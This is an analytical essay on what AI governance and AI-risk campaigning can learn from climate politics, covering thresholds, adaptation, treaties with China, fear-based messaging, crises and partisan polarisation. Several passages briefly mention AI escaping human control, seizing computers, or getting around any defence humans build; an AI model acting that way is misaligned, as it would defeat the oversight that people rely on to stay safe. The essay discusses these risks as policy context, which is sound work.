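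A reader replied that climate activism is mostly a bad example, arguing that progress came from officials who quietly approved subsidies and from the markets that followed, while visible politics did harm. Subsidies did matter, but officials need a legislature to fund them, and legislators respond to organised support.

The advice to build organisations early holds even if AI moves quickly. The advice to be patient depends on Newman's 2023 judgement that the really serious risks were still some way off, and it suits gradual harms better than sudden ones. A policy that prevents a tenth of a degree of warming does some good whatever happens later, but, as Newman concedes, merely delaying an apocalypse by a few years is not acceptable.

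### Dates and thresholds

*Notes* warns AI researchers against repeating the climate movement's mistake with 1.5°C, a target that many people took for a cliff edge. When 2024 became the first full year above it, campaigners had to explain that passing it did not mean they had lost. The essay applies the same criticism to arguments over when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and recommends asking which preparations would help under any forecast.

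This works well as advice about timing. Better security at AI companies, for example, is useful whether a dangerous system arrives in 2028 or 2045. But AI may still have cliffs. Newman expects spam and job losses to grow steadily with capability, but makes an exception for the point at which AI could escape human control. Nobody knows where that point is, so any limit lawmakers choose will be partly arbitrary. They will still need to set one, because companies can't comply with a rule that doesn't specify a number.

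The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a more encouraging precedent for campaigners. A reader of *What AI governance can learn from climate* complained that its parallels were true but gave people in AI little to act on. The author replied that the protocol worked because scientists gave governments specific things to measure, and proposed legally binding capability tests that a system must pass before release. The author conceded that such tests are hard to set while AI changes so fast. They are also less direct than measuring chlorine in the air, because they measure only what a system did on some chosen tasks.

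### Adaptation

Climate campaigners long treated adaptation as surrender. Al Gore wrote in 1992 that believing we can adapt to almost anything is "ultimately a kind of laziness". *Notes* says that Gore had changed his mind by 2008, but that defences against floods and heat were decades behind by then. *Notes* warns that AI safety researchers may likewise neglect everything except prevention. It quotes researchers at GovAI, an AI policy institute, who argue that controlling which systems get built becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, so society also has to reduce the damage those systems can do.

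The lesson about adaptation transfers well to hacking, fraud and unemployment. Companies can fix their software before attackers have the best tools, and governments can set up insurance for lost wages before people lose their jobs. The lesson helps much less with extinction, which would leave nobody to adapt. Some defences could still lower that risk, since well-protected computers would be harder for an AI system to seize. But Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, who also want stronger defences, expect that AI will eventually be able to get around any defence humans build.

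### China and the cost of leaving a treaty

Many climate campaigners once saw China as a saboteur of climate negotiations, with some reason. It refused binding targets for years and contributed to the failure of the 2009 Copenhagen summit. It now makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable power than all other countries combined, though it is still the largest emitter. *Notes* concludes that people in AI should not rule China out as a partner, and suggests that talk of an arms race suits American companies that want to avoid regulation.

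The history shows that a government's position can change a great deal in 15 years, but not that China would accept limits on AI. China can sell solar panels, and it could build them without trusting anyone else to do the same. A country that holds back its most capable AI gives something up and has to trust its rivals to hold back too. According to an article from Chatham House, a London think tank, that trust is missing, especially over military uses. The climate example is therefore a good reason to keep talking to China, though it doesn't help much in predicting the result.

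A treaty can supply some of the missing trust if countries face a penalty for leaving. *What AI governance can learn from climate* contrasts the Paris Agreement, which countries can leave without penalty, with the Montreal Protocol, which restricted trade with countries outside it. An AI treaty could similarly deny outsiders access to markets. This lesson looks sound because it depends on how governments respond to penalties, not on anything peculiar to the atmosphere. But the Montreal Protocol was also easier to comply with, because manufacturers could find replacements for the banned chemicals.

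### Fear and consensus as ways to persuade

Newman and *Notes* both advise against leading with doom. *Notes* says that constant fear about climate produced denial and helplessness, and that arguments about daily life, such as school days lost to heat, worked better. It cites an Anthropic survey in which 64 percent of people worried about job losses and 27 percent about rogue AI, the lowest figure of all. Newman wants campaigners to describe AI as a problem people can work on, without pretending that success is certain.

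Neither essay includes experimental evidence that fear backfired, and people can worry about jobs and still want limits on dangerous AI. In an October 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a US opinion research centre, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Campaigners who switch to everyday harms may also win policies that do nothing about loss of control, such as a law that helps people who lose their jobs to retrain.

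*Notes* also raises the concern that AI campaigners lack the scientific consensus that reassured policymakers about climate, and may not have time to build one. Campaigners may not need consensus to get governments' attention. The political scientist Bentley Allan, quoted in Katzenstein's 2025 chapter *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that climate scientists influenced the agenda without removing large uncertainties, by presenting warming as a security problem with uncertain and possibly catastrophic consequences.

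Consensus may matter more for public support. *The gateway (mis)belief model* cites research by Aklin and Urpelainen in which emphasising scientific disagreement, for example by putting agreement at 80 percent instead of 98, significantly reduced support for environmental policies. AI experts disagree much more than that about the risk of extinction, so campaigners can't honestly copy the climate movement's appeal to a 97 percent consensus.

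### Waiting for a disaster

Some people in both fields privately hope for a crisis just big enough to force action. *Notes* says crises rarely do, citing Hurricane Sandy in 2012, Pakistan's floods in 2022 and the European heatwaves of 2026, none of which brought change in proportion to the problem. It adopts the writer Roman Krznaric's view that rapid change needs a disruptive movement and ideas ready to replace the old system, as well as a crisis. According to *Notes*, AI policy has the ideas but no broad movement.

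Some survey data fit this. *Tracking Public Beliefs About Anthropogenic Climate Change* found that Hurricane Sandy had no lasting effect on what people in New Hampshire believed about climate change. This is a weak test, since the storm only brushed the state, and a survey in flooded parts of New Jersey might have found a lasting effect.

Chatham House takes nearly the opposite view, that binding global rules on AI may be possible only after a crisis. Its examples are the Chernobyl accident, which led to international nuclear safety rules, and the 2008 financial crash, which led to stricter requirements for banks. The precedents may have turned out differently because the cause was easier to see in some than in others. People knew which reactor had exploded, whereas a storm like Sandy could have happened without climate change. If Carlsmith is right that AI harms may be easier to trace, an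 AI accident would be more like Chernobyl than like Sandy.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a small test of how people respond to a crisis. *Notes* predicts the usual sequence of shock, excuses and fading interest. Three months after the attack, the public was still uneasy and stricter rules looked possible, though they might not pass. Both pieces agree that a crisis helps only those who have prepared for it. Chatham House adds that crises have not reliably produced good rules. Relying on a disaster to teach us would also be reckless, because the worst one might kill everyone.

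### How warming became a party issue

In 2001 most Americans in both main parties accepted that humans were causing global warming. Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* compares the 2001 and March 2026 shares of each group that blamed human pollution more than natural changes.

| Group | 2001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 72% | 90% |
| Independents | 59% | 65% |
| Republicans | 52% | 28% |

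The gap between the parties grew from 20 points to 62 while agreement in the scientific literature rose above 99 percent. Pew Research Center (2026) asks a different question and finds a gap of 54 points, and its gap has been at least 46 points in every survey since 2016. The split affects policy. Gallup notes that the Trump administration has taken steps to reverse the climate policies of Democratic presidents, so progress made in steps can be reversed the same way.

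Researchers disagree about why Republicans became more skeptical of climate change. Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, blame a backlash against Democratic politicians. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls from 1986 to 2014 with a computer analysis of news coverage, and found that messages from party leaders, especially Democrats, were correlated with changes in climate skepticism. Because correlation can't prove cause, they also ran an experiment on 3,000 Americans, which gave more evidence that the messages had an effect. *From reflexivity to anti-reflexivity* puts more weight on conservative rhetoric and disinformation.

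Both explanations could be partly right, since organized denial can supply the doubts and party loyalty can determine who accepts them. But they lead to different advice. If disinformation did most of the damage, campaigners should expose it, whereas if partisan backlash did, a famous Democrat who takes up the cause may harm it.

Evidence from other countries gives some support to the idea that politicians lead the split. *Ideological polarization on anthropogenic climate change is stronger among politicians* compared politicians and citizens in eight countries and found that right-leaning politicians were less likely than right-leaning citizens to accept that humans are changing the climate. In both groups, political views predicted belief much better than education did, so better science teaching alone probably wouldn't close the gap.

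### Party and AI in 2026

By autumn 2026, Americans had not divided over AI as they had over climate change. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll in which majorities wanted the government to protect workers and keep AI under human control. Ortutay and Sanders report that 64 percent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. Concern about the pace crossed party lines, and few people thought either party was better at handling AI.

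That could change. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, arguing that China would gain an advantage, and 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. If Democratic leaders campaign on this, Merkley and Stecula's findings suggest that Republican voters may become less worried.

Worry about AI's effect on the environment already looks partisan. In Gallup's March poll, 46 percent of Americans, including most Democrats, worried a great deal about the environmental impact of AI data centres (UPI, 2026). No more than 38 percent of Republicans worried that much about any environmental issue on the list, and only 6 percent worried that much about climate change.

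Some people object that the climate comparison is too partisan to help. In one online discussion among people who worry about AI, a participant suggested the comparison because it was honest and likely to persuade the left. Others replied that its association with the left was the problem, because conservatives would reject AI risk immediately if it sounded like climate change. One preferred to compare AI labs to labs that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, though disputes over the origin of covid have made that subject partisan too.

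*AI scares and changing public beliefs* (2023) also treats climate as a warning about how campaigners can lose half the public. It argues that most people did not yet hold strong or tribal views on AI, and that campaigners should try to persuade them with modesty and respect before they do, because forceful argument and overstated certainty drive listeners away.

The objection is plausible, and The Dossier shows that some conservatives already treat the resemblance as a reason to dismiss AI risk. But whether most listeners would react that way is still a guess. Researchers could easily test it by giving two random groups the same warning about AI, adding a sentence about climate change for one of them, and comparing the reactions of Republicans and Democrats. Until someone has a result like that, the safest course is to fit the comparison to the audience. Bregman was writing for progressives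 who accept climate science, so the comparison helps explain AI risk to them. In a speech to Congress, it could lose more support than it gains.

### Whether fear of AI crowds out other worries

A 2023 *Nature* editorial urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* discusses the editorial and cites a *Washington Post* article in which critics accused people worried about AI of obsessing over one catastrophe to the exclusion of others. Researchers can test whether fear of a distant danger reduces concern about present ones.

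In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and others still read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. All participants then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how serious those outcomes would be.

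The items about extinction made people more worried about catastrophe, raising their ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. The best evidence that the items distracted people from present harms came from the second experiment, in which those who read them rated the impact of these harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and there was no such drop in the third, larger experiment.

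Reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about biased software, at least for the few minutes a survey lasts. But survey participants could rate every danger as serious, while newspapers have limited front-page space and regulators have fixed budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction in its review of the evidence, saying that the experiments count against a simple form of distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

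The experiments also don't settle whether AI crowds out climate change. Hoes and Gilardi asked about the importance of other societal issues, but their article reports results only for AI. As a rough indication, Gallup found in March 2026 that 44 percent of Americans worried a great deal about climate change, close to the record of 46 percent in 2020, although AI had been in the news for more than three years. The figure might have been higher without AI, and the poll came before the alarm of that autumn. Gallup repeats the question every March, so its 2027 poll will show whether worry about the climate fell after that.
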